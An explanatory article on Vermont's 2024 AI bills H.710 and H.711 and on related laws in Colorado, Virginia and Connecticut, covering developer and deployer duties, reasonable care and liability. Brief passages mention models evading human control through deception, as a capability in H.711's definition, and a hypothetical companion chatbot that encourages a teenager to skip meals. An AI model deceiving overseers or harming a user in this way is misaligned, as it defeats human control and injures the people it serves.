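# Vermont's 2024 AI bills H.710 and H.711: duties for developers and deployers

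## Where did the two bills come from, and who backed them?

Representative Monique Priestley, a Democrat, introduced two bills on artificial intelligence (AI), H.710 and H.711, in the Vermont House of Representatives on 9 January 2024. H.710 was meant to stop AI systems from discriminating when businesses and other bodies use them to decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It also would have set rules for generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. H.711 covered a wider class of "inherently dangerous" systems and would have set out when the companies behind them were liable for harm. The House sent both bills to its Committee on Commerce and Economic Development the same day. Neither bill left that committee or became law.

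Vermont's H.710 and H.711 were among the first few state AI bills that tried to cover many industries at once. MultiState's *States Broaden the Scope of AI Regulation* (2024), a review of that January's bills, reports that states had until then mostly dealt with single uses of AI, such as sexual or political deepfakes.

### The legal ideas in the bills

Both bills split the companies concerned into developers and deployers. A developer builds an AI system or substantially modifies one, and a deployer puts it to use. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants, and a hospital uses the program to choose whom to interview, the firm is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. The split follows who knows what. The firm knows what data went into the program and how well it did in testing, while the hospital knows who applied and what it did with the rankings. (H.711 also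 counts whoever owns a system as a developer.)

The hospital's choice of interviewees is a consequential decision, meaning one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to credit, criminal justice, education, employment, health care, housing or insurance. Under H.710, an AI system is "high-risk" if it makes such a decision or is a controlling factor in it. A program that schedules the hospital's cleaning rota is not high-risk. H.710 mainly addresses algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system contributes to unjustified differential treatment of a protected group, or to an unjustified difference in how a decision affects that group.

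The bills require companies to take reasonable care to prevent this. That is the ordinary standard of negligence law, and it means taking the precautions a sensible person would take against foreseeable harm. A developer that tested its hiring program for racial bias and fixed what it found may well have met the standard, even if some bias remained, while one that never checked probably has not. The standard is difficult for companies because nobody can say in advance exactly what a court will consider reasonable.

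A rebuttable presumption eases that difficulty. If a company has done what the statute lists, such as writing the required documents, the judge assumes that it used reasonable care unless the other side brings enough evidence to overcome that assumption. These lists often include an impact assessment, a written account of a system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards.

H.711 included a private right of action, which lets people who are harmed sue companies themselves. Some consumer laws leave enforcement to the state's Attorney General, whose office has limited staff and has to pick its cases. When individuals can sue as well, companies can expect many more lawsuits. MultiState singled out the provision, noting that the same issue had been fought over in state privacy bills and was a key reason Congress had not passed a federal privacy law.

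The NIST framework is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published in January 2023. It gives guidance on how an organisation should find, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems. Companies don't have to follow it, but state bills can give it force by using it as a standard. For instance, a Virginia bill from January 2024 required each deployer's risk programme to be at least as stringent as the NIST framework or another recognised one.

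### Priestley and the co-sponsors

Priestley was in her first term, having joined the House in 2023, according to her official biography, the Vermont Legislature's *Representative Monique Priestley*. She represents Bradford and has worked in technology for 24 years, including as Director of Digital at a Seattle education software company. She also sat on the committee that received her bills. A House calendar from that June (Vermont Legislature, 2024) lists her as presenting the committee's amendment to another technology bill, S.289, on the design of online services for children.

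The Vermont Legislature's *H.710* (2024) lists thirteen sponsors, and its *H.711* (2024) lists twelve of the same members: Priestley, Elizabeth Burrows, Heather Chase, Kevin Christie, Stephanie Jerome, James Masland, Tristan Roberts, Laura Sibilia, Katherine Sims, David Templeman, Kirk White and Jonathan Williams. Peter Anthony sponsored only H.710. *Bill Sponsors* (2024), from the legislation tracker LegiScan, lists Sibilia as an independent and the other twelve as Democrats.

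No Republican sponsored either bill, and the sponsors made up less than a tenth of the 150-member House. Vermont had a Democratic legislature and a Republican governor, and MultiState counted it, with Virginia, among the politically divided states where such a bill would need support from both parties.

### H.710 and the Connecticut drafts

*AI regulation frameworks emerge in Va., Vt* (2024), published on 22 January by the state politics outlet Pluribus News, gives the fullest account of how the bills came about. It described one of Priestley's two bills as largely mirroring a Virginia bill. Delegate Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat and former technology lawyer, wrote the Virginia bill, HB 747, the Virginia General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Developer Act* (2024).

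H.710 was probably not copied from HB 747, at least not from the published bill. The bill history in the Virginia Public Access Project's *Artificial Intelligence Developer Act* (2024) shows that Maldonado filed HB 747 on 9 January 2024, the day H.710 had its first reading. The two bills more likely drew on a common source. Pluribus News reported that James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, had shared drafts of his own AI bill with both Priestley and Maldonado while they were writing theirs. Maroney's bill was the last of the three to be released. In mid-February, Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024) reported that its release was planned for the following week.

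Maroney shared drafts as part of a larger plan. In May 2023 he told reporters that he planned to convene a group of state legislators to study AI, and more than 60 lawmakers joined the first cohort, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. Maroney told the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) that the idea grew out of conversations about privacy law with Robert Rodriguez, the senator who later sponsored Colorado's 2024 AI law. The two had seen that legislators knew little about what their counterparts in other states were drafting or how they got bills passed.

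The group wanted common definitions that members could use in their own states' bills, according to Pluribus News' *Q&A* with Maroney. Bloomberg Law described the group as devoted to avoiding a patchwork of different state laws, which technology companies had warned would be a heavy burden. Much of H.710's wording was therefore meant to match that of bills in states such as Connecticut and Virginia, so that a company could learn one set of terms and apply it in several states.

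Vermont's H.710 and HB 747 use the same seven fields for consequential decisions and share many identically worded passages. Both regulate generative AI alongside high-risk systems. But HB 747 puts the duty of reasonable care on deployers alone, and mainly requires developers to document a system's purpose, its known limits, and how they evaluated it. H.710 also puts the duty on developers, and adds the rebuttable presumption for those that follow its rules. It also has a rule on watermarks for AI-generated content that HB 747 lacks.

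The definitions also differ, and the Virginia bill's are clearly narrower. Its "algorithmic discrimination" covers only discrimination that state or federal law already prohibits, whereas Vermont's definition depends on whether the difference in treatment or impact is unjustified. HB 747 also excludes four kinds of system from the high-risk category, including systems for "a narrow procedural task" and systems that do preparatory work for an assessment. The wording of these exceptions is nearly the same as in the European Union's AI Act, so the borrowing extended to European law. H.710 has no such exceptions. A company that used AI to sort loan applications into folders before a human read them would have had a decent argument for exemption under the Virginia bill and a weaker one under Vermont's.

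Maldonado described her bill as balancing innovation with the protection of citizens. It also stalled on 5 February 2024, when a House committee postponed it until 2025, according to VPAP.

### H.711 and the Center for Humane Technology

Priestley drafted H.711 with the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit known for campaigning against the harms of social media. Camille Carlton, then the Center's senior policy manager, told Pluribus News that the Center had looked for Vermont lawmakers to sponsor a comprehensive AI bill.

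Carlton said that the thinking behind the bill drew on what the Center had seen with social media. Eight months earlier, she and Neikrie, of the political reform group Issue One, had made that argument in *To Move Forward with AI, Look to the Fight for Social Media Reform* (Carlton and Neikrie, 2023). They argued that Congress had waited until social media was too entangled with daily life to regulate well, and that generative AI was heading the same way, with many of the same companies in charge. They concluded that lawmakers should regulate how companies design products, instead of chasing bad content afterwards, and force companies to open their systems to outside researchers. They also wanted lawmakers to change companies' incentives, for example through a duty of care like the one in the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that would require platforms to prevent and mitigate harm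 to minors.

That third lesson shows most plainly in H.711, which would have put a duty of care on developers of inherently dangerous systems. The lesson and the bill are not quite the same, though, because Carlton and Neikrie likened the duty of care to a fiduciary standard, which binds a trustee to put a client's interests first. Reasonable care in negligence law is less demanding, since it lets a company pursue its own profit so long as it takes sensible precautions. The Center continued to press for liability after H.711. Pluribus News later reported on a framework from the Center's staff that would treat AI like any other consumer product and make developers and deployers liable under product liability law.

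Carlton also said in January 2024 that H.711 took a risk-based approach organised around the NIST framework. She said it was meant to put responsibility on "the largest developers of high-risk products" while protecting small businesses, innovators and consumers. The bill's central definition, of an inherently dangerous system, fits this aim only loosely. It covers dual-use foundational models, which must have at least 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but it also covers high-risk systems and generative AI systems of any size.

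Vermont's reputation for strong consumer law attracted the Center. The state had also taken an early interest in AI, setting up a task force in 2018 and, in 2022, an advisory council and a Division of Artificial Intelligence within its Agency of Digital Services. The Division oversees the state government's own use of AI and does not regulate private companies. The Center also knew the legislature from other work. Carlton appears on the Vermont Legislature's witness list for the children's online design bill of the same session.

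Priestley's reasons had more to do with Vermont's size. She told Pluribus News that the state was "small enough that we are nimble," called it "a cool incubator," and pointed to Burlington, its largest city, as a technology centre.

She planned to prioritize H.711 over H.710. Her remarks explain why she thought Vermont should act, but not why this bill mattered more to her. One plausible reason is that Virginia and Connecticut had bills much like H.710, so its ideas would be considered there whatever happened in Vermont, while H.711 had no close counterpart. H.711 was also the broader bill.

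### First reactions

Tatiana Rice, a lawyer at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank in Washington, called the Vermont and Virginia bills the first comprehensive AI legislation of 2024. LexisNexis' *'First Comprehensive AI Legislation' of 2024* (2024) repeated the label a week later for H.710 and HB 747. The label was a slight overstatement, since MultiState found broad AI bills from New York and Oklahoma in the same batch, and Washington State had a bill on AI discrimination that month.

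Rice told Pluribus News that the first states to act would strongly influence other legislatures, which want their laws to be consistent and to work together. The precedent was consumer privacy, where a Washington State bill became the model for laws elsewhere despite failing repeatedly in Washington. Rice's employer, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), had a stake in the matter because it favoured coordination between states. By October 2024 it was convening the multistate group of lawmakers that Maroney had started.

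The first industry response came from BSA, a trade group for business software companies whose members include Microsoft and IBM. In its 2021 framework for AI regulation, BSA had urged lawmakers to distinguish developers from deployers and require impact assessments for high-risk systems. Matt Lenz, who ran BSA's work in the states, saw "aspects of these approaches" in the Vermont and Virginia bills and called that a positive step, but said the bills "can be further improved to ensure they work in practice." BSA reposted his remarks on its site in *Matthew Lenz Urges States To Follow BSA's AI Regulatory Framework* (Jenkins, 2024) without specifying the improvements.

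BSA's positions elsewhere in 2024 suggest that it would have thought H.710's separate rules for generative AI went too far, and that H.711 went further still by including a private right of action. BSA did support some AI legislation. In February 2024, Axios (2024) reported that it was asking Congress to require impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI. In September, BSA (2024) gave a presentation to a Colorado task force that listed what it liked about that state's new law, including its focus on high-risk uses and the Attorney General's exclusive power to enforce it.

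## What would H.710 have required, and how did it compare with Colorado's law?

H.710 would have required companies to check their AI systems for discrimination before anyone complained, and to record their findings in writing. For example, a landlord in Burlington with 30 employees might buy a tenant-screening program from a software vendor. The program uses each applicant's credit history and eviction records to give a score from 0 to 100, and the landlord rejects everyone who scores below 60. Because housing is one of the bill's seven fields and the score determines who gets an apartment, the program would be a high-risk system, with the vendor as its developer and the landlord as its deployer.

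A program like this can discriminate without any data on race. Suppose it lowers the score of anyone a landlord has ever sued, including tenants who won. If landlords in the area have sued Black tenants on weak grounds more often than white tenants, Black applicants will get lower scores for reasons that have little to do with whether they pay the rent.

### The vendor's duties

Section 1002 would have required the vendor to use reasonable care to prevent this. In practice, the vendor would probably have had to compare scores between groups, notice that dismissed cases were lowering some groups' scores, and address it. It would also have had to give the landlord documents on the program's purpose, its known limits and how the vendor had tested it. The landlord can't see inside the program, so he depends on these documents to judge whether it suits his applicants.

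The bill forbade only unjustified gaps in scores. The vendor could argue that people who have failed to pay rent before are more likely to do so again, so a gap that comes from real arrears is justified. That argument is much weaker for cases that a court dismissed. Judges would have had to decide the many situations between these two case by case.

A vendor that had followed the bill's rules would have had the rebuttable presumption in its favor in court. The Attorney General could still have won, for instance by producing an email exchange in which an engineer pointed out the problem with dismissed cases and a manager told her to leave it.

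### The landlord's duties

Section 1003 would also have placed a duty of care on the landlord and set out how to meet it. He would have needed a risk management programme, a standing set of rules about who checks the software, how often, and what happens when something looks wrong. He would also have had to notify applicants that he was using the system. Without that notice, an applicant rejected without explanation has no reason to suspect a scoring program or ask what it got wrong.

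The impact assessments would have been the most work. The landlord would have needed one before he first used the program, another within 45 days of the end of each year, and another within 45 days of any significant update. If he started in March and the vendor released a major new version in June, he would have needed one assessment before the March start, a second by about the end of July, and a third by the following 14 February. The vendor would have held much of the information for these assessments, so the scheme relied heavily on the vendor's documents.

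### Generative AI

Sections 1004 and 1005, on generative AI, would have imposed a duty of care that went well beyond discrimination to cover emotional and reputational injury and intellectual property. It could have applied to a chatbot that invents a criminal conviction for a real person, or an image generator that reproduces an artist's work. Generative systems would also have needed an assessment before release.

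Reasonable care is harder to define for a chatbot than for the tenant-screening program. That program does one job, and its vendor can list most of the ways it might go wrong. People can ask a chatbot about almost anything, so almost any kind of injury is foreseeable in a general way, and a developer would have had little idea which precautions a court would consider sufficient.

The bill would also have required watermarks or other labels on AI-generated content. A watermark is a pattern inside an image, recording or text that software can detect. Search engines and social media platforms would have had to tell users that such content came from AI. This was sensible because a hidden mark doesn't help someone scrolling through pictures unless the site detects it and displays a notice.

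### Enforcement

Section 1007 left enforcement to the Attorney General alone, so the rejected applicant could not have sued under H.710. She could have sued under H.711's private right of action if that bill had passed, and she could have brought a claim under federal fair housing law regardless of either bill.

Until 31 March 2026, companies would also have had 60 days to fix a violation before the Attorney General could act. A landlord who had never written an impact assessment could have avoided enforcement by writing one after receiving a letter. That would have worked well for missing paperwork but done less for people the landlord had already turned away, because the flats would have gone to someone else.

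The bill would have given companies a further defence if they followed the NIST framework and fixed problems they learned of from user feedback. For example, a vendor that followed the framework could have raised this defence if an applicant complained that its program had counted a dismissed case against her and the vendor then corrected the program. The idea was to reward companies for listening to complaints they might otherwise prefer not to hear.

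### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a similar law on 17 May 2024, four months after Priestley introduced H.710. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) also separates developers from deployers, requires both to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and gives those that follow its rules a rebuttable presumption that they used such care.

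H.710 and Colorado's law both derive from the Connecticut drafts that Maroney shared with Priestley. Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate Dems make AI bill a 2025 priority* (2024) describes Colorado's law as based on Maroney's bill. H.710 came before Colorado's law, so it can't be a copy of it, and nothing suggests that Colorado copied Vermont.

H.710 covers a system that is a "controlling factor" in a consequential decision, while Colorado's act covers one that is a "substantial factor". Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024), in *U.S. State AI Legislation*, trace "controlling factor" to a 2023 California bill and "substantial factor" to Maroney's Connecticut bill, from which Colorado took it. Maroney released that bill only after H.710 had appeared, so H.710's wording may come from an earlier draft of his, although Priestley could also have chosen the narrower term herself.

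A tenant-screening program with a cut-off score of 60 would be high-risk under both H.710 and Colorado's act. If a manager instead reads every application and treats the score as one of five considerations, Colorado's act would still apply, because it covers any AI output that assists in the decision and is capable of altering the outcome. Under H.710, the landlord could have argued that the program was not high-risk because the score did not control the decision.

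Rice and colleagues call this the most debated question for state lawmakers. Civil rights groups said a "controlling factor" test would let a company avoid the law by having an employee rubber-stamp the software's recommendations. Industry representatives worried that a broad test would cover spreadsheets and scheduling tools. "Substantial factor" was meant as a compromise, but neither side liked it.

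Evidence from New York City gives some support to the civil rights groups' worry. The city's law on hiring software applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Rice and colleagues cite an investigation of 391 employers there, which found only 18 audit reports and 13 transparency notices. Some of the other employers may have decided that the law didn't apply to them because a human was involved, while others may have ignored it or used no such software. The figures don't show how many employers fall into each group.

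Colorado's law defined algorithmic discrimination more narrowly than H.710 did. It covered "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, while H.710 covered unjustified ones, so H.710 arguably reached more kinds of unfairness in the systems it covered. Colorado's law applied to more systems, although it exempted those for narrow procedural tasks.

#### After a rejection

H.710 and Colorado's act differed most in what they offered people after an unfavorable decision. H.710 would mainly have given a rental applicant notice that an AI system was in use. Colorado's act required a landlord who used such a system in rejecting an applicant to give her the principal reasons, including how much the system contributed to the decision, what type of data it processed and where the data came from. She could then correct wrong information and appeal, with a human reviewing the decision where technically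 feasible.

These rights would work well for the applicant with the dismissed eviction case. She would learn that an eviction record counted against her, and could send in the court's decision and ask a person to look again. The rights would do less for an applicant whose data was accurate but whose score was low because the program weighed that data unfairly. That applicant would have no error to correct and couldn't see other people's scores.

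Colorado tried to address that problem by requiring reports to the Attorney General. A developer that discovered through its own testing that a system already in use had caused discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have done so, had 90 days to tell the Attorney General and every deployer it knew of. A credible report from a deployer triggered the same duty. A deployer that discovered discrimination also had 90 days to report it. These rules gave developers a reason to test less, since those that tested most carefully would find the most to report. The duty of care still encouraged testing, because a developer that never tested would have struggled to show that it had taken any care.

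#### Small businesses and generative AI

The landlord with 30 employees would have had fewer duties under Colorado's act, which exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the risk programme, the impact assessments and the public statement about their systems. To qualify, he could not train the program on his own data, had to use it as the vendor intended, and had to give applicants any suitable impact assessment the vendor supplied. He would still have owed applicants reasonable care, notice, reasons and an appeal.

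H.710 defined a deployer by what someone used a system for, not by how many people they employed. Rice and colleagues report that some lawmakers oppose small-business exemptions because civil rights laws don't generally contain them, and an applicant loses the flat whether the landlord has 30 employees or 3,000. But small landlords are also the least able to assess a scoring program. Colorado's approach seems better because it let them rely on the vendor's assessment while keeping their duties to the applicant.

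Colorado's act left out nearly everything H.710 had on generative AI. It did not require watermarks and imposed no duty of care for reputational injury or intellectual property. It did require companies to tell consumers that they were dealing with an AI system, unless this was obvious. A generative system could still be high-risk if someone used it for a consequential decision, for example if a landlord pasted applications into a chatbot and asked it to rank them.

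The two were similar on enforcement. Colorado also gave the Attorney General exclusive authority and ruled out private suits. It had no 60-day period for fixing violations, but it offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a problem while following either the NIST framework and an international standard or another recognised framework. The defence covered problems found through user feedback, internal reviews or adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail.

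### Delay, lawsuit and repeal in Colorado

Polis signed the 2024 act with reservations. The National Law Review reported that he urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before its start date of 1 February 2026. According to an update to Werner's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024), lawmakers only postponed that date, to 30 June 2026, in a special session in August 2025.

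In March 2026 a working group unanimously proposed a narrower law. Representative Brianne Titone, one of the original sponsors, said there were "many caveats to their 'yes' votes," according to Mondaq's *Big Week on the AI Legislation Front* (2026).

Meanwhile xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, had asked a federal court to stop Colorado from enforcing the act. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court issued a temporary restraining order on 27 April. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) explains that the Attorney General had joined xAI in asking for the pause, so the court did not have to decide whether the act was lawful. The order barred the Attorney General from acting on any violation that occurred up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction. It also covered any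 replacement that lawmakers passed in that session.

Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports of discrimination to the Attorney General. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, when the old text is repealed. The 2024 duties therefore still took effect on 30 June 2026, but only the Attorney General could enforce them, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) notes that he had confirmed he would not do so that summer.

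Under the new law, the landlord must still tell applicants that he uses the program, but a prominent notice or link near the application form is enough. If the program materially influences a rejection, he has 30 days to explain its role in plain language and say how to find out more. The applicant can correct factual errors and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable." The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and must not simply default to the score. These requirements for human review are stricter than those in the 2024 act, though the "commercially reasonable" qualification could weaken them considerably.

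Until 2030, the new law also gives companies 60 days to fix violations, the same period H.710 would have allowed. Colorado's lawmakers budgeted $46,190 for the Attorney General's department to carry out the law in its first fiscal year, assuming the department would need less than half of one extra employee. With so little added staff at the department, the law will depend heavily on companies complying voluntarily.

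### The argument over the original duties

Critics of the 2024 act objected mainly to its cost. Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime," according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and companies pushed hard for changes. The related bill in Connecticut drew the same complaint. Connecticut senator Hwang warned that a mistake in regulating such a fast-moving field was a matter of "life or death" for many businesses, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2024). Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said regulation could stifle AI startups.

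The tenant-screening example partly supports this argument. A vendor can spread the cost of testing over thousands of customers. Colorado's act exempted the landlord with 30 employees from most of the paperwork, but one with 60 would have had to run a risk programme and write a new assessment every year, and after each substantial modification, for software he didn't build and can't change. Maroney evidently saw the problem. Pluribus News reported that his 2025 bill would exempt deployers of off-the-shelf systems from some requirements.

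Supporters of Colorado's act thought its duties were modest. *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), a press release on Manny for Colorado, the campaign site of House sponsor Manny Rutinel, said the act set "reasonable standards for transparency and accountability." Rice and colleagues describe a stricter approach in earlier versions of a California bill, which prohibited deployers from using tools that resulted in algorithmic discrimination, however careful the deployer had been. Industry representatives preferred a duty of care in principle, while consumer advocates feared it would fall short of existing civil rights standards.

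The best reason for the original duties is that discrimination by software shows up in patterns. A rejected applicant sees only one score, while the vendor can compare thousands and the landlord can compare everyone he accepted with everyone he turned away. A law that relies on explanations and appeals leaves the person with the least information to find the problem. Colorado's replacement leaves existing discrimination law in place and divides liability between developers and deployers according to fault, but someone who brings a discrimination case will no longer be able to assume there is an impact assessment to request.

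The cost argument is therefore stronger against the larger landlord's paperwork than against the vendor's duty to test. Colorado could have cut the paperwork and kept the testing duty. Nobody enforced the 2024 act, so its costs and benefits can only be guessed at.

### Virginia and Connecticut

Lawmakers in the two states with bills closest to H.710 got further than Vermont's did, but then faced opposition from their governors. After Virginia's HB 747 stalled, Delegate Michelle Maldonado introduced HB 2094, which the state Senate passed by 21 votes to 19 in February 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March, as CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed* (2025) reports. Maldonado said she would bring back a scaled-back version in 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *Virginia Lawmaker Reveals Plan to Regulate AI in Healthcare*.

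Connecticut's Senate passed Maroney's bill by 24 votes to 12 in April 2024, according to MarketBeat's *Connecticut Senate passes wide-ranging bill to regulate AI* (2024). The bill died after Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat like Maroney, threatened to veto it because he objected to one state acting alone. Maroney's multistate group had tried to address that objection by sharing drafts, but this could do little to reassure a governor until other states passed them. The Senate passed a new version in 2025, and the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Trump's Push to Ban State Level AI Regulation* (2025) reports that it failed in the House under another veto threat from Lamont.

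## What would H.711 have required of "inherently dangerous" AI systems?

H.711 would have covered far more software than H.710. It defined an inherently dangerous AI system as any high-risk system, dual-use foundational model or generative AI system. Even a small business using a chatbot to write product descriptions would have been using an inherently dangerous system. Priestley reintroduced most of the bill's text in the Vermont General Assembly's *H.341* (2025).

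### The definition

The high-risk category covered H.710's consequential decisions and other uses, including running critical infrastructure such as a power grid, influencing voters, and sorting people by race, religion or another protected characteristic. AI in vehicles, medical devices and product safety systems was also high-risk, as was any system that collected biometric data, such as face scans, without consent.

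A use counted if it was reasonably foreseeable, even if nobody had yet tried it. People can foreseeably use a general chatbot to rank job applicants or write campaign leaflets, so a court might have treated most chatbots as high-risk too. *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*, a proposal from the Center for Humane Technology, which helped draft H.711, also uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable." It acknowledges in a note that foreseeability may be hard to prove when the technology changes so fast, and suggests letting a federal agency define it.

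H.711 defined a dual-use foundational model as a broadly trained model with at least 10 billion parameters that performed well at tasks posing serious risks to security, health or safety, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

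Most of this wording came from *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), an executive order that President Biden had signed ten weeks earlier. The order set its threshold at "at least tens of billions of parameters", which leaves some doubt about whether a model with 12 billion qualifies. H.711's figure was clearer. But the bill dropped the order's statement that a model still counts if its developer has added safeguards against dangerous uses. Without it, a developer could have argued that a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents doesn't perform well at making them. The argument would have been weak for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can often train the refusals away.

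The 10-billion-parameter threshold would hardly have mattered for language models, because generating text was enough to make even a one-billion-parameter model running on a phone inherently dangerous under the bill. The dual-use label also brought no extra duties. A model that could help someone build a weapon would have faced the same rules as one that could only write harmless text, and any difference in what those rules required would have depended on what a court considered reasonable care. The Center's framework doesn't treat generative AI as a separate category, which fits better with its aim of covering only the riskiest systems.

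President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The revocation would not have affected H.711, because the bill contained its own definition. The Center's framework refers to the order instead, so a law modeled on the framework would have cited an order that was no longer in force.

### Duties before and after release

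Most of the paperwork would have fallen on deployers. Before deploying an inherently dangerous system in Vermont, a deployer would have had to file a safety and impact assessment with the state's Division of Artificial Intelligence, and another every two years after that. It would also have had to update the assessment after a major change in the system's purpose or data. The assessment would have covered foreseeable misuse, the training data, and how the deployer would monitor the system after deployment.

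Deployers of high-risk systems would also have had to send the Division test results after one, six and twelve months, showing how reliable the system was, whether its reliability had changed, and what the deployer was doing about it. This was a good idea, because software often does worse in use than in testing. A program for sorting emergency patients that did well on young adults in Boston might do badly on older patients in rural Vermont.

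Checking on private companies would have been a new job for the Division. If a deployer failed to file, the Division would have told it to do so and, after 45 days, reported it to the Attorney General.

Deployers would also have needed a risk management programme at least as stringent as the NIST framework, though the bill allowed for a company's size. Developers could not have released an inherently dangerous system without documented testing that met the same standard. The testing rule would have been awkward to apply because the framework doesn't set a passing score.

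Both developers and deployers would have owed reasonable care to avoid nine kinds of foreseeable harm:

- crimes and other unlawful acts
- unfair or deceptive treatment
- physical, financial, relational or reputational injury
- psychological injury that a reasonable person would find highly offensive
- offensive intrusions on privacy
- violations of intellectual property rights
- discrimination
- distortion of someone's behavior that leads to physical or psychological harm
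- exploitation of a group's age or disability to distort behavior in the same harmful way

The list goes well beyond ordinary negligence law. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that the general duty of care covers harm to people and property, with more limited duties for emotional and reputational harm. It isn't clear what a "relational" injury is, although damage to a marriage might be one. The last two items closely follow the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which would have banned such systems, whereas H.711 would have required only reasonable care to avoid the harm.

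### Who could sue, and for what

Unlike H.710 and Colorado's 2024 act, H.711 would have let any consumer harmed by a violation sue for damages, legal costs and a court order to stop the violation. If the violation was intentional, the court could also have awarded punitive damages, which go beyond the consumer's losses to punish the defendant.

The bill would also have made a violation an unfair practice under Vermont's consumer protection law. That law already lets consumers sue, but it caps extra damages at three times what the consumer paid, according to *Civil penalty* in the Vermont Statutes Online. Someone who had paid $10 a month for a chatbot for six months could get at most $180 on top of their losses, and a user of a free chatbot would get nothing extra. H.711's punitive damages were not tied to price, which matters because people often use such software for free.

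The Attorney General could have asked a court to issue an injunction, dissolve a company, or revoke its permission to do business in Vermont. The Vermont Statutes Online's *Restraining prohibited acts* already allows the same remedies against any business that commits unfair practices, along with penalties of up to $10,000 for each one. The existing law reserves dissolution for Vermont corporations, so an AI company incorporated in Delaware would probably have risked losing only its permission to do business in Vermont.

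### Negligence, despite the name

H.711 would have imposed a less strict kind of liability than the phrase "inherently dangerous" suggests. Under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting, is strictly liable, which means they must pay for the harm it causes however careful they were.

The Supreme Court of Vermont adopted the rule for explosives in *Malloy v. Lane Construction Corporation* (1963). Shock waves from the company's blasting had damaged the Malloys' house. The Malloys didn't accuse the company of carelessness, and a trial court dismissed their case. The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal, reasoning that some useful activities cause damage even when done carefully, and that those who benefit should bear the cost.

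The Malloys would have lost under H.711, because a developer that took reasonable care would not have been liable even if its system had seriously hurt someone.

Courts might in theory apply strict liability to AI without a statute, by treating it as an abnormally dangerous activity. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law excerpted in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, sets two conditions for this. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful, and it must not be in common use. Using a chatbot clearly fails the second condition. Training the most powerful models might meet it, since only a few companies do that. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to recognize new abnormally dangerous activities.

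The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, takes the approach that H.711's name suggests by declaring the development of frontier models abnormally dangerous and making their developers strictly liable. But it applies only to catastrophes, such as at least 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage, and only to developers that have used enormous amounts of computing power. It exempts deployers. H.711 set a milder standard but had a much wider scope, so it would have covered many ordinary injuries that the model bill does not.

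Legal scholars disagree about which liability standard suits AI. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to dynamite and pet tigers, whose owners are liable for harm even when they have taken precautions. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence, partly because it takes more account of AI's benefits to people other than its developers and users. But Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate risks, and concludes that governments need to regulate before harm occurs. H.711's compulsory testing would have partly met that need, but companies would have produced their own assessments, and the bill did not require an outside expert to check them.

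### A companion chatbot

Suppose a 40-person start-up in Burlington offers a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend. The chatbot runs on a language model licensed from a large AI company in California. A 15-year-old in Rutland talks to the chatbot every night for three months. She tells it that she wants to lose weight, it encourages her to skip meals, and she ends up in the hospital.

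The start-up is the deployer. H.711 would have required it to file an assessment with the Division before launch and set up a risk programme. It probably wouldn't have had to provide the three sets of test results, because companionship isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The AI company is the developer. It would have had to test the model to the NIST standard and tell the start-up about foreseeable risks, but it wouldn't have had to file anything with the Division unless it also deployed the model.

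The girl could have sued both companies through a parent, and the Attorney General could have brought a separate case. The main question would have been whether each company took reasonable care. The Center for Humane Technology proposes a test that weighs how likely and serious the harm was against the cost of a safer design and any loss of usefulness. A filter that recognized talk of skipping meals and ended the role-play would have cost little and removed nothing of value. If neither company had one, a jury might well have found both careless.

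The start-up would have argued that it followed the AI company's instructions. The bill protected deployers that followed the developer's instructions, as long as they weren't also developers themselves. This defence would have failed if the instructions barred users under 18 and the start-up never checked ages. It might also have failed if the start-up had trained the model further to sound more affectionate, because anyone who substantially modified a system became a developer. H.711 didn't settle whether such fine-tuning was a substantial modification, but H.341 later did.

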